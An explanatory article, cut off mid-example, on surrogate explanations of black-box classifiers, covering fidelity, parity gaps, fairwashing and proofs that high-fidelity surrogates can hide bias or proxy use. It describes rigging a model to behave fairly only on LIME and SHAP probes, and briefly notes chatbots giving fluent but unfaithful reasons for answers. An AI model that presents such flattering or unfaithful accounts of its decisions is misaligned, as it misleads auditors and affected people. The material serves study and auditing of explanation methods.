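# Model rationalization: choosing a surrogate that agrees with a black box but tells a preferred story

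## What is a surrogate explanation, and what does fidelity measure?

A surrogate explanation is a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, so that people can read how its decisions supposedly come about. Suppose a bank decides on loans with a model that pools the votes of a thousand decision trees. Some of the applicants it refuses ask why. Printing a thousand trees would help nobody, and the bank may not want to show them anyway, so it answers with five lines:

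```
if income is below 20,000              then refuse
else if missed payments are 2 or more  then refuse
else if years in the job are 3 or more then approve
else if debt is above half of income   then refuse
else                                        approve
```

The thousand-tree model is the black box. Outsiders can observe its decisions, but its workings are either hidden by the bank or too complex to follow. Even if the bank published all thousand trees, its customers might not understand them. The five lines are the surrogate. The bank is the explainer, and the applicants, or a regulator acting for them, are the audience.

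Someone at the bank fitted the five lines to decisions that the black box had already made, and many other short lists would have fitted about as well. Researchers call it rationalization when the explainer picks a surrogate that agrees with the black box but misrepresents it in a flattering way. Fidelity is the number usually offered as evidence that a surrogate deserves attention.

### Rule lists and trees

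The bank's answer is a rule list. The reader starts at the top and applies the first rule whose condition holds. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives a real example, which predicts whether an offender will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no for everybody else. A man of 22 with five prior offences meets only the third condition, so the list predicts that he will reoffend.

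The order of the lines matters. The bank's third line approves people with three years in a job only if they also earn at least 20,000 and have missed at most one payment, although those conditions don't appear in the line itself.

CORELS, an algorithm by Angelino and colleagues, learned the reoffending list from recorded outcomes, so the list is a predictor and doesn't explain another model. If the same algorithm were trained on a black box's decisions instead, the resulting list would be a surrogate for that black box.

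A decision tree asks questions too, but the next question depends on the last answer. Here is a small one for the same bank:

```
missed payments 2 or more?
   yes: income 50,000 or more?
           yes: approve
           no:  refuse
   no:  debt above two thirds of income?
           yes: refuse
           no:  approve
```

Every rule list is a decision tree, as Angelino and colleagues point out, and every decision tree has an equivalent rule list. But when size is limited, rule lists with at most k conditions per rule can express strictly more than decision trees of depth k, according to *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019).

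### The whole model, or one decision

The bank's list is a global explanation, since it claims to cover every decision that the black box makes. A local explanation covers one decision and claims nothing about the rest. The best-known method for producing one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. It works like this for a text classifier:

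1. Take the document and make many variations of it by deleting words at random.
2. Ask the black box for its output on each variation, usually a probability.
3. Give each variation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, with at most K words in it.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

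where x is the original case, z a variation, f(z) the black box's output and g(z′) the surrogate's output for the same variation, written as a list of words present or absent. D is a distance, and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts as "local". What the audience sees is a handful of features with weights. In the authors' medical illustration, sneezing and headache count towards a diagnosis of flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

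Ribeiro and colleagues say that a good local fit does not carry over to the whole model, because a feature that matters around one case may hardly matter elsewhere. They thought the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling around a case as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### Fidelity

For a global surrogate c, a black box b and a set of cases X, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two give the same output:

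$$\text{fidelity}(c)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbb{1}\bigl[c(x)=b(x)\bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they don't. For a local surrogate, the formula covers a single case, so *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) scores its fidelity as 1 or 0. LIME's weighted error also measures how closely a surrogate matches the black box, but on a finer scale.

The measure comes from work in the 1990s on neural networks, which often predicted better than decision trees but which nobody could read. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, proposed an algorithm called TREPAN that treats the network as an oracle. It asks the network to label the training cases, invents further cases where the real ones run thin, and grows a tree that imitates the answers. Fidelity steers the growth. At each step TREPAN expands the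 node n with the highest value of

$$\text{reach}(n)\times\bigl(1-\text{fidelity}(n)\bigr)$$

so it works first on the places where many cases arrive and the tree still disagrees with the network.

On four tasks, the finished trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. Agreement with the network is separate from accuracy. On the heart-disease data, the network was correct for 84.5% of patients and the tree for 81.8%, while the two agreed on 94.1%. A surrogate with high fidelity must also reproduce most of the black box's mistakes. The definition of fidelity has barely changed since. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) restates it, and the research on misleading surrogates uses it unchanged.

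Here is the calculation for the bank's rule list, on ten invented applicants from two groups, A and B. Income is in thousands, and debt is a percentage of income.

| Applicant | Group | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Debt | Black box | Rule list | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 45 | 0 | 6 | 20 | approve | approve | yes |
| 2 | A | 38 | 1 | 4 | 60 | approve | approve | yes |
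| 3 | A | 52 | 2 | 9 | 10 | approve | refuse | no |
| 4 | A | 30 | 0 | 1 | 30 | approve | approve | yes |
| 5 | A | 16 | 0 | 2 | 40 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 6 | B | 41 | 0 | 5 | 30 | approve | approve | yes |
| 7 | B | 18 | 0 | 7 | 10 | approve | refuse | no |
| 8 | B | 27 | 3 | 2 | 50 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 9 | B | 33 | 0 | 1 | 70 | refuse | refuse | yes |
| 10 | B | 15 | 1 | 3 | 80 | refuse | refuse | yes |

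The outputs match for eight applicants out of ten, so the fidelity is 0.8.

### What the number depends on

Fidelity can change with the set X even when the surrogate stays the same. The black box refused applicants 5, 8, 9 and 10, and the rule list refuses all four. If the bank measures fidelity only on the people who complained about a refusal, it can truthfully report 100%, but a surrogate that refuses everybody would also score 100% on them. On the six approved applicants, the rule list's fidelity is 67%.

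Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, measured fidelity on cases held out from the extraction algorithm, because cases the surrogate had already seen would bias the estimate, and because cases from the real distribution make each kind of case count as often as it occurs in practice. An average can still hide low fidelity on the cases people care about. *NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rule lists from neural networks, therefore also reports fidelity on the network's errors alone, since people often want an explanation when a model has got something wrong.

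Fidelity also depends on the kind of surrogate allowed. On the ten applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone already scores 0.6, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Using only the first line of the bank's list and approving everyone else scores 0.7. The small tree above agrees with the black box on every applicant except number 5 and scores 0.9. A list with a separate line for each applicant would score 1.0 but explain nothing. In his thesis, Craven let TREPAN's trees grow to 31 internal nodes, up from 15 in the earlier paper, and fidelity on the four shared tasks rose by between 0.9 and 3.4 percentage points. He changed other settings too, so the increase can't be attributed to size alone, but he does describe a trade-off in which larger trees sometimes agree more with the black box but are harder to read.

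Sometimes no surrogate of the permitted kind can explain the black box's behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of an image model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains an image model's predictions by which patches of the image are present or absent, so it cannot represent the brown tone of the whole picture.

Third, fidelity depends on what counts as an output. Most black boxes compute a score and then cut it at a threshold. If the bank's model gives one applicant a 51% chance of repaying and another 97%, and approves both, a surrogate that approves both has perfect fidelity on these cases, even if it misses the difference between a close call and an easy one. Fidelity can also understate how well a surrogate matches the model. Craven extracted a tree from a network that forecast the daily movement of the dollar against the German mark. The tree and the network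 agreed on the direction on only about 80% of days, and adding nodes hardly helped. Yet simulated trading on the tree's predictions produced a profit curve close to the network's. Craven explains that the network's forecasts clustered around zero, where a tiny difference flips the label, while the tree followed the large movements well. This was one of his weaker surrogates by the formula, but I would trust it as a description of what the network had learned about the market more than the 80% suggests.

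Matching scores avoids the threshold but requires other choices, because a linear surrogate can output any number while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two remedies. The explainer can fit the surrogate to log-odds, which have no such limits, but then its weights describe changes in log-odds, which are further from the decision than probabilities are. Or the explainer can squash the surrogate's output into the right range, but then the weights no longer have linear effects on the output and are harder to interpret.

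### The parity gap and the suing group

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate agrees with the black box. To check whether the surrogate also reveals a fault in the black box, researchers need a measure of that fault. The most common is the parity gap, which is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions.

$$\text{parity gap}=\bigl|P(\text{favourable}\mid A)-P(\text{favourable}\mid B)\bigr|$$

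In the table, the black box approves four of the five applicants in group A and two of the five in group B, so its gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. For comparison, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports gaps for four types of black box trained on standard datasets. The gaps were 0.02 to 0.03 between women and men in predictions of credit-card default, and 0.24 to 0.28 between African-American and white offenders in predictions of reoffending.

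A parity gap does not prove discrimination by itself. Group B in the table carries more debt, and the formula does not account for that. Other measures compare only people with the same true outcome, such as approval rates among those who would have repaid. The parity gap requires only the decisions and the group labels, which makes it convenient for an outsider with little other data.

The suing group is the set of people whose decisions the surrogate is supposed to explain. The name comes from a scenario in Aïvodji and colleagues' 2019 paper, in which a group of people complains of unfair treatment and its members ask how the model reached its decisions. A single explanation has to fit as many of them as possible. In a second scenario, one person complains alone and receives a local explanation. A parity gap can't be computed for one person, so the researchers compute it over the complainant's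 neighbourhood, the most similar people in the data.

The term "suing group" can mislead, because in the experiments the group includes people who received favourable decisions as well as people who received unfavourable ones. It is a slice of a public dataset, separate from the cases that trained the black box. Both kinds of decision are needed to measure the parity gap. If the suing group contained only people the bank refused, the approval rate would be zero in both of the groups being compared, so the gap would be zero however the bank treated them.

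On the ten applicants, both surrogates reveal a gap in approval rates between the groups. The rule list approves three of five in group A and one of five in group B, which matches the black box's gap of 0.4, and the tree exaggerates it to 0.6. Surrogates have exposed faults in real models too. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME showed that the decision rested on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. The researchers had no stake in making the classifier look good, but a bank that explains its own refusals has one. An audience that accepts the bank's five lines because of their fidelity is assuming that a surrogate that agrees with the black box will also show the black box's faults.

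## What makes a surrogate a rationalization rather than an explanation?

People rationalize when they give respectable reasons for something they did on other grounds. A manager who fires someone out of personal dislike may point to late arrivals, which may even be real. Applying the word to surrogates takes some care, because a surrogate has no motives and every surrogate leaves something out. Two research groups have proposed definitions that disagree about fairly ordinary cases.

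### A surrogate that is fairer than its black box

Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) define two kinds of explanation, then define a kind of rationalization based on each. A *model explanation* is a global, readable model c derived from a black box b and a set of cases X. An *outcome explanation* is a local one, derived from b and a single case x. The definitions allow any process f that produces c, so TREPAN and LIME both qualify.

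A *model rationalization* is a model explanation that meets one more condition:

$$\varepsilon(c, X, s) > \varepsilon(b, X, s)$$

Here, s is a sensitive attribute such as sex or race, and ε is any fairness score where higher means fairer. An *outcome rationalization* adds the same condition to an outcome explanation, but makes the comparison over V(x), the neighbourhood of x.

| | Whole model | One decision |
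|---|---|---|
| Explanation | c = f(b, X) | c = f(b, x) |
| Rationalization | c = f(b, X), and c is fairer than b on X | c = f(b, x), and c is fairer than b on V(x) |

If fairness is measured by the parity gap, a model with a smaller gap is fairer. The black box has a gap of 0.4 on the bank's ten applicants. A list with only the first line of the bank's rule list refuses anyone with an income below 20,000 and approves everybody else. It approves four of the five applicants in group A and three of the five in group B, a gap of 0.2, so it meets the definition of a model rationalization. The full five-line list doesn't, because it has the same gap as the black box.

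The definition doesn't require fidelity. A surrogate that approves everyone has a gap of zero, so it counts as a rationalization of any black box with a gap above zero, however often the two disagree. Aïvodji and colleagues add fidelity in the text that follows, where they say that rationalization leads to fairwashing when the surrogate has high fidelity and is significantly less unfair than the black box, but they set no threshold for either. When Aïvodji and colleagues restated the definition in 2021, under the name "global fairwashing attack", they again required only that the surrogate be fairer. They introduced fidelity just afterwards, as the quantity that the attacker tries to maximise under a cap on unfairness.

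For a single decision, even the fidelity requirement constrains the surrogate very little. Suppose the bank refuses a woman and she complains. The surrogate "refuse everyone" matches that decision, so its fidelity is 1. It also refuses all her neighbours, whichever group they belong to, so its parity gap is 0. Both scores are perfect, although the surrogate explains nothing. The definition of a rule list that Aïvodji and colleagues use allows this surrogate, since a list may have no rules and only a default answer.

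The definitions don't mention intent either. The 2019 paper describes a company that fears an audit and a dishonest party that picks a convenient surrogate from several candidates, but f can be any process. If an analyst fits the shortest list she can find, never looks at the gap, and happens to end up with a surrogate that is fairer than the black box, she has produced a model rationalization. She would also satisfy the 2021 definition, although it uses the more hostile-sounding word "attack".

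Both versions also use only a fairness score. Suppose the black box refused applicant 9 because she belongs to group B. The five-line list gives her debt as the reason. That reason is false, but the list is not a rationalization by this definition because its gap equals the black box's.

### An explanation that leads the audience to the wrong decision

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, start from the audience. They imagine a user who has to decide whether to trust a black box B and has only an explanation E to go on. The explanation is misleading if

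$$O(E) \neq O^*(B)$$

where O(E) is 1 if the user trusts B after seeing E, and 0 otherwise, and O\*(B) is 1 if B really is trustworthy. The definition works in both directions. It covers a user who trusts a bad model, and it also covers a user who rejects a good one.

To decide which models deserve trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani built a "black box" simple enough to read, showed it to some of the people in their study, and treated their verdict as correct. Under this rule, a black box deserves trust if the audience would trust it after seeing how it works. The rule is sensible for a study of manipulation because it compares the effect of an explanation with what the same kind of audience would otherwise have decided. But the audience can overlook problems. If people think postcodes are harmless, a model that uses postcodes to keep out a minority counts as trustworthy, and an explanation that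 persuades them to trust it doesn't count as misleading.

This definition also omits fidelity, but Lakkaraju and Bastani include it in their estimate of user trust. They divide the inputs into desired features, which users expect a trustworthy model to use, prohibited features, which users expect it not to use, and features that users don't care about. They estimate that a user will trust the black box if the explanation contains the desired features, omits the prohibited ones and reaches some minimum fidelity. Fidelity therefore helps persuade users but doesn't protect them, since Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead.

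The two definitions come apart as follows.

| Surrogate | Does the black box deserve trust? | A rationalization, for Aïvodji and colleagues? | Misleading, for Lakkaraju and Bastani? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone, and the audience doesn't believe it | no | yes | no |
| Has the same parity gap as the black box but hides its use of race, and the audience is convinced | no | no | yes |
| Makes the black box look less fair than it is, and the audience rejects the black box | yes | no | yes |
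| Makes the black box look fairer than it is, and the audience trusts the black box | yes | yes | no |

The fairness definition is easy to apply, but it excludes false reasons that don't change the score. The audience definition covers any false reason that changes what people decide. It excludes falsehoods that still lead people to the right decision, as in the last row, where the audience trusts a good model because of a flattering story. It also makes "misleading" depend on the audience, since the same surrogate can mislead a law student but not a statistician.

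### Plausible and faithful

Research on language software has names for the distinction behind the audience definition. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning. Their example is a system with an extra component that learned from human-written explanations to write a reason for each decision. The component learns what human explanations sound like, but its training doesn't tie its sentences to how the decision was made. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

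The bank's five lines are plausible because people expect banks to look at income, missed payments and debt. They would be just as plausible if the black box ignored debt. Fidelity is a separate property that measures how often the surrogate's outputs match the black box's. High fidelity makes a surrogate more plausible, but it does not establish faithfulness. This distinction is easy to miss because many papers use "faithful" for surrogates that merely agree with the black box. Aïvodji and colleagues, for example, write that their fairer surrogates remain faithful to the original model.

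*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that plausibility is better understood as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. People explain things to learn or teach, to check what another person has understood, to assign blame, or to justify themselves and persuade. The paper concludes that pursuing plausibility in explanations of AI is an ethical issue. On this view, judging a surrogate depends mainly on what the bank was looking for when it chose the list, which neither of the formal definitions includes.

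### Misrepresentation, selection and concealment

A full rationalization meets three conditions: the surrogate misrepresents some property of the black box, the explainer chose it for that reason, and the explainer conceals the choice. Separating these conditions lets us distinguish cases that the formal definitions treat alike.

| | Misrepresents a property | Chosen for that property | Choice concealed |
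|---|---|---|---|
| Honest approximation | no | no | no |
| Accidental distortion | yes | no | no |
| Disclosed simplification | yes | yes | no |
| Concealed choice | yes | yes | yes |

The bank's ten applicants can illustrate all four. Imagine that a regulator wants to know how differently the bank treats the two groups.

The five-line list approximates the black box without misrepresenting the gap between groups A and B. It refuses two people whom the black box approved, but they come one from each group, so the errors cancel out.

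If an analyst chooses the one-line list because it is shorter, she reduces the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 without looking at it, so the distortion is accidental.

Another bank picks the same one-line list because of its small gap, perhaps to show its staff what a fairer rule could look like. The list is a disclosed simplification because the bank tells everyone that the real model has twice the gap.

The last bank also picks the one-line list because its gap is small, but it gives the list to the regulator as an account of how its model decides. This bank conceals its choice, and most people would want to reserve the word "rationalization" for this case.

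Three of these four banks use the same surrogate, with the same fidelity and the same gap. They differ in what they were looking for and what they told people, and the list doesn't show either. Misrepresentation is a relation between the surrogate and the black box, so someone with access to both can check for it. Selection and concealment are facts about the explainer's conduct. A surrogate can therefore make its black box look better than it is, and mislead everyone who reads it, even if nobody intended to rationalize.

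The table leaves out a case where the bank's model really is fair, but the bank still searches for a fair-looking surrogate and doesn't disclose the search. The surrogate doesn't misrepresent the model, but the regulator should learn very little from it, because this bank would have presented a fair-looking surrogate whether or not its model was fair.

### Doesn't every explanation select and distort?

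Some legal scholars would find this sorting too lenient. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explainability should meet certain conditions before anyone makes it a moral requirement, let alone a legal one, and that current methods often don't meet them. They call algorithms that produce explanations after the fact "insincere-by-design" and say they are often of very little value to lawmakers who want transparency. Where appropriate, they would rather have models that people can read directly, and openly accept the loss of accuracy that this sometimes brings.

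If the bank made its decisions with the five-line list itself, it would have no second model to choose and so could not choose a flattering one. This advantage holds even if the explainer acts in bad faith. But the critique is too broad as an account of rationalization. By its standard, the careful analyst and the bank that concealed its choice are equally insincere, because both fitted a surrogate after the fact.

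The opposite complaint is that the sorting is too strict, because selection and distortion are normal in good explanations. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain to each other. Miller reports that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Explanations are also contrastive, meaning that someone who asks why the bank refused her usually wants to know why it refused her instead of approving her. And they are social, since the explainer fits the account to what he thinks the listener already believes. On this evidence, choosing a surrogate to suit an audience is a normal part of explaining.

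Science goes further and uses explanations that are knowingly false. This is the core of the defence by Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, who answers what he calls the rationalization objection. He reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. Its outputs don't match the black box's outputs perfectly.
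3. A model with both defects probably gives no significant understanding of the black box.

Fleisher accepts the first two and denies the third. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules never interact, yet students who learn it come to understand something about gases. Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations. They make a model simple enough to grasp, and they can also carry information. Because the law sets the interactions to zero, a physicist can learn from it that they hardly affect the pressure under ordinary conditions. LIME sets the weights of minor features to zero, and Fleisher argues that a loan applicant can learn from this, in the same way, which features hardly mattered to the decision on her loan.

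He also defends idealizations that leave out factors that matter. Vampire bats feed unsuccessful hunters from their own meals, and biologists explain how this could evolve with a model of repeated exchanges between two bats. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and mode of reproduction do affect evolution, but biologists leave out their effects to make the payoff from returning favours visible.

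This second kind of idealization makes rationalizing surrogates harder to condemn. A bank could admit that race influences its decisions but say that its surrogate leaves race out to highlight the role of income. On Fleisher's account, however, which causes to focus on depends on the interests of the people who need the explanation, including those affected by the decisions. Biologists who read about the bats want to know about returned favours, and they already know that no population is infinite. A refused applicant or a regulator may want to know whether race played a part, and the surrogate doesn't show them that it did.

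A workable criterion is that selecting an explanation becomes dishonest when the selection distorts something the audience will rely on and the explainer does not tell them. Fleisher's position is compatible with this. He writes that when a bank tells an applicant it refused her because of her low income, income must really have driven the decision, or the bank has failed to respect her right to an explanation. His defence of surrogates shows that they can give understanding in principle, but he leaves open how often they do and concedes that different explanation methods often disagree about the same decision.

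*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) gives an example of a simplification that failed the first half of the criterion. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the institute later removed the simplification. The gas law contains falsehoods too, but this one distorted the division between farms and roads, which anyone deciding who should cut emissions has to rely on. By the criterion, the simplification was a fault but not a dishonest one, because RIVM chose it to save computation and not for its effect on farmers.

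Sullivan also explains why the second half of the criterion matters more for surrogates than for physics. The gas law's usual audience knows roughly where it stops working, but loan applicants don't know where the bank's five lines stop working. In her framework, a surrogate that passes every mathematical test can still fail at the last step if it misleads its readers, and she names fairwashing as one way this can happen.

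Applying the criterion requires a judgement about what the audience will rely on, and different audiences rely on different things. London's Tube map, another of Sullivan's examples, straightens the lines and distorts the layout of the tunnels. This doesn't matter to passengers changing trains, but it can mislead a visitor who uses the map to judge whether two stations are within walking distance. Similarly, a short list of rules may help an applicant see what to change before she applies again, but mislead a regulator about how the two groups are treated. An honest explainer would have to say which use the list is good for.

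It also matters what counts as disclosure. A general remark that the list is simplified is not enough, because readers still can't tell what the simplification distorts. Lakkaraju and Bastani warned all their participants that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, and the misleading explanations won people's trust anyway. A useful disclosure would name the distorted property and give the black box's own figures. The last of the four banks would have to write that its model approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, whereas the list approves 80% and 60%, and the flattering list would then be of little use to the bank.

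### Other things called rationalization

An explainer can also leave the explanation tool alone and alter the black box so that the tool gives a misleading account of it. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Aïvodji and colleagues, showed that a model's owner can make LIME underestimate the model's unfairness, and can do the same with SHAP, another popular tool, which scores each feature's contribution to a decision. Both tools test the black box on invented variations of a case. The altered model produces unbiased-looking outputs for the invented cases and stays biased for real people. An auditor who distrusts the bank's choice of surrogate can fit her own, but if the bank has rigged the black box against LIME, running LIME herself won't help.

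The word is also used for language models, in a sense closer to the everyday one. After answering a question, a chatbot can give reasons that may have had no part in producing the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on this problem, notes that such an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. Researchers can't observe those computations directly as reasoning, so they test faithfulness with indirect measures that rest on different assumptions. The thesis reports that the results can vary across tasks and models, and it treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Unlike in the bank's case, no explainer need have picked the reasons from a set of candidates. Fidelity is also hard to apply, because a paragraph of reasons, unlike a rule list, usually doesn't determine what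 the model would answer in other cases.

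## Why does agreement with the black box not show that a surrogate is honest?

A surrogate can agree with its black box on 96% of cases and still be badly wrong about something important. The few disagreements may all fall on one group and hide the black box's gap between groups. Even a surrogate that agrees on every case may give the wrong reasons for the decisions. I treat the hidden gap and the hidden reason separately because raising fidelity to 100% removes only the hidden gap.

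### A few disagreements can hide a large gap

Suppose a bank's black box has decided 10,000 loan applications, 8,000 from a majority group and 2,000 from a minority. It approved 50% of the majority and 30% of the minority, a parity gap of 0.20. The bank could offer either of two surrogates, which are invented, as are these numbers.

The flattering surrogate copies every decision the black box made about the majority. In the minority, it approves 400 people whom the black box refused and copies the other decisions.

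The clumsy surrogate makes mistakes at the same rates in both groups. It approves 90% of the people the black box approved and 5% of the people the black box refused.

| | Black box | Flattering surrogate | Clumsy surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority approved, of 8,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,800 |
| Minority approved, of 2,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 610 |
| Parity gap | 0.20 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Disagreements with the black box | | 400 | 730 |
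| Fidelity | | 96% | 92.7% |

Anyone who ranks the two surrogates by fidelity will prefer the flattering one, but a regulator who saw only that one would find nothing to investigate. The clumsy surrogate, despite its lower fidelity, would show the regulator roughly how differently the bank treats the two groups.

Fidelity depends on how often the surrogate disagrees with the black box, regardless of which group the disagreements affect or in which direction. The clumsy surrogate makes more mistakes, but most of them cancel out within each group. In the majority, it removes 400 of the black box's approvals and adds 200, and in the minority it removes 60 and adds 70. The flattering surrogate makes 400 mistakes, all affecting the same group in the same direction.

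Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the exact relation. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let m be the average of c(x) − b(x) within a group, that is, the surrogate's output minus the black box's. If the gap is the majority's approval rate minus the minority's, then

$$\text{gap}(c)-\text{gap}(b)=m_{\text{majority}}-m_{\text{minority}}$$

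For the flattering surrogate, the right-hand side is 0 − 0.20, which removes the whole gap. For the clumsy one, it is −0.025 − 0.005, or −0.03. A surrogate therefore preserves the gap if and only if its net error is the same in both groups, whatever its fidelity, so the five-line list for the ten applicants could show the right gap with a fidelity of only 0.8.

The clumsy surrogate's figure of 0.17 also follows from a more general result in *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), which studies classifiers that predict real outcomes, such as whether someone reoffends. If a classifier has the same error rates in both groups, the gap in its decisions is the gap in the outcomes multiplied by a factor, its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. With the black box's decisions in place of the outcomes, the factor is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and the surrogate's gap is 0.85 × 0.20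 = 0.17. Equal error rates can shrink a gap, but they remove it only if the surrogate approves people at the same rate whether the black box approved or refused them, which would make it useless as an explanation.

A surrogate's mistakes usually fall unevenly across groups even when nobody is trying to make the black box look good, so an uneven pattern is weak evidence of bad faith. Balagopalan and colleagues tested four popular explanation methods on two types of black box, with data from finance, healthcare, law-school admissions and criminal justice. Fidelity differed between groups by up to 7%, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the overall average. Retraining the surrogates with more weight on the neglected groups reduced these gaps in some settings but did not remove them.

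### How much can a given fidelity hide?

There is a limit to how much of a gap a surrogate can hide at a given fidelity, and it depends on the size of the smaller group. Let q be that group's share of the population. Let d₁ be the share of the smaller group on which the surrogate and the black box disagree, and d₂ the same for the larger group. Overall disagreement is the weighted average

$$1-\text{fidelity}=q\,d_1+(1-q)\,d_2$$

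Disagreement on a share d₁ of a group can move that group's approval rate by at most d₁. The gap between the groups can therefore change by at most d₁ + d₂. Since q is no larger than 1 − q, the weighted average above is at least q(d₁ + d₂). Dividing by q gives

$$\text{hidden part of the gap}\;\le\;\frac{1-\text{fidelity}}{q}$$

In the loan example, q is 0.2, so a surrogate with 96% fidelity can hide a gap of at most 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.20. That is the entire gap, and the flattering surrogate hides all of it. For the clumsy surrogate, the limit at its fidelity is 0.365, which is more than the whole gap, but its actual error was 0.03.

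The derivation adapts a proof from *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019), which studies how much accuracy a fair predictor must lose. Zhao and Gordon show that if a predictor selects both groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true outcome rates. They don't discuss surrogates. The derivation here replaces the true outcomes with the black box's decisions and converts the result into overall fidelity. They do note that overall error can be small even when the error for a minority is large, because overall error weights each group by its size.

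The bound also gives the highest fidelity a surrogate can have if it completely erases a gap of 0.20.

| Minority's share of the population | Highest possible fidelity with no visible gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 10% | 98% |
| 5% | 99% |
| 1% | 99.8% |

The smaller the harmed group, the fewer decisions a surrogate has to change to conceal the harm. If the minority makes up 1% of the 10,000 applicants, there are 100 of them, and changing 20 decisions is enough. To guarantee that a surrogate understates the gap by no more than 0.02 for a group making up 5% of applicants, a regulator would have to require 99.9% fidelity. Simple surrogates rarely get near that, so in practice an ordinary fidelity score gives a small group almost no protection. The problem is worse for groups defined by several traits, such as older women from one ethnic minority.

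A surrogate can also hide the gap while matching the black box equally well in both groups. Suppose it turns 800 majority approvals into refusals and 200 minority refusals into approvals. Both groups now have an approval rate of 40%, and the surrogate's fidelity is 90% in each. It changes 1,000 decisions instead of 400. Zhao and Gordon's result implies that if a surrogate equalizes the approval rates, its disagreement rate in at least one group must be half the gap or more, here 10%. No such surrogate can therefore keep both groups' disagreement rates below the 10% reached here.

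The bound is an upper limit that a simple surrogate may not reach. To reach it, the flattering surrogate has to pick out 400 refused minority applicants and nobody else. A five-line rule list can't list them by name, so it needs a condition that many of them meet and few others do. Suppose the best one available picks out 500 refused applicants, 400 from the minority and 100 from the majority. Approving all of them lowers the fidelity to 95% and leaves a gap of 0.0125, which would still serve a dishonest bank well. If the condition caught 1,000 majority applicants instead of 100, the fidelity would drop to 86% and the gap would rise to 0.125. The result depends on how well the permitted rules can separate the groups, which varies by dataset. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues found surrogates with less than half of the black box's unfairness on all four datasets they tried, with fidelity above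 81% on the least favourable dataset and above 96% on the most favourable.

### The same decisions for different reasons

If the surrogate never disagrees with the black box on a population, it approves and refuses the same people, so its parity gap and every other fairness score that an auditor can calculate from the decisions must also be the same there. Perfect agreement is stronger than matching any particular set of scores, since Matsui Smola and Smola prove that a model can pass every test on a finite checklist of fairness criteria and still fail another one, as long as the two groups' data differ.

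It leaves plenty of room for a hidden reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this in their Theorem 3.1, which states that a surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. The proof is a small construction:

1. There are two features. Users want the model to use x₁ and object to its using x₂.
2. In the population, x₁ and x₂ always have the same value.
3. The black box outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0.
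4. The surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ is at least 0.

The two models make the same prediction for everyone, but the black box uses only the prohibited feature and the surrogate uses only the desired one. Under Lakkaraju and Bastani's rule for estimating trust, users would reject the black box if they could read it but accept it after reading the surrogate. The surrogate is called "potentially" misleading because that rule is an assumption about how people react. The theorem's one constructed example proves that such a pair exists, but not how common the problem is.

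Postcodes make the construction easier to picture. A postcode is the usual example of a *proxy*, a feature that carries information about another feature because the two are correlated. Imagine a town where everyone in group A lives in the north and everyone in group B lives in the south. The bank's black box approves people in group A who earn at least 20,000, but asks people in group B for 30,000. The bank publishes this surrogate:

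```
if postcode is north and income is 20,000 or more  then approve
else if income is 30,000 or more                   then approve
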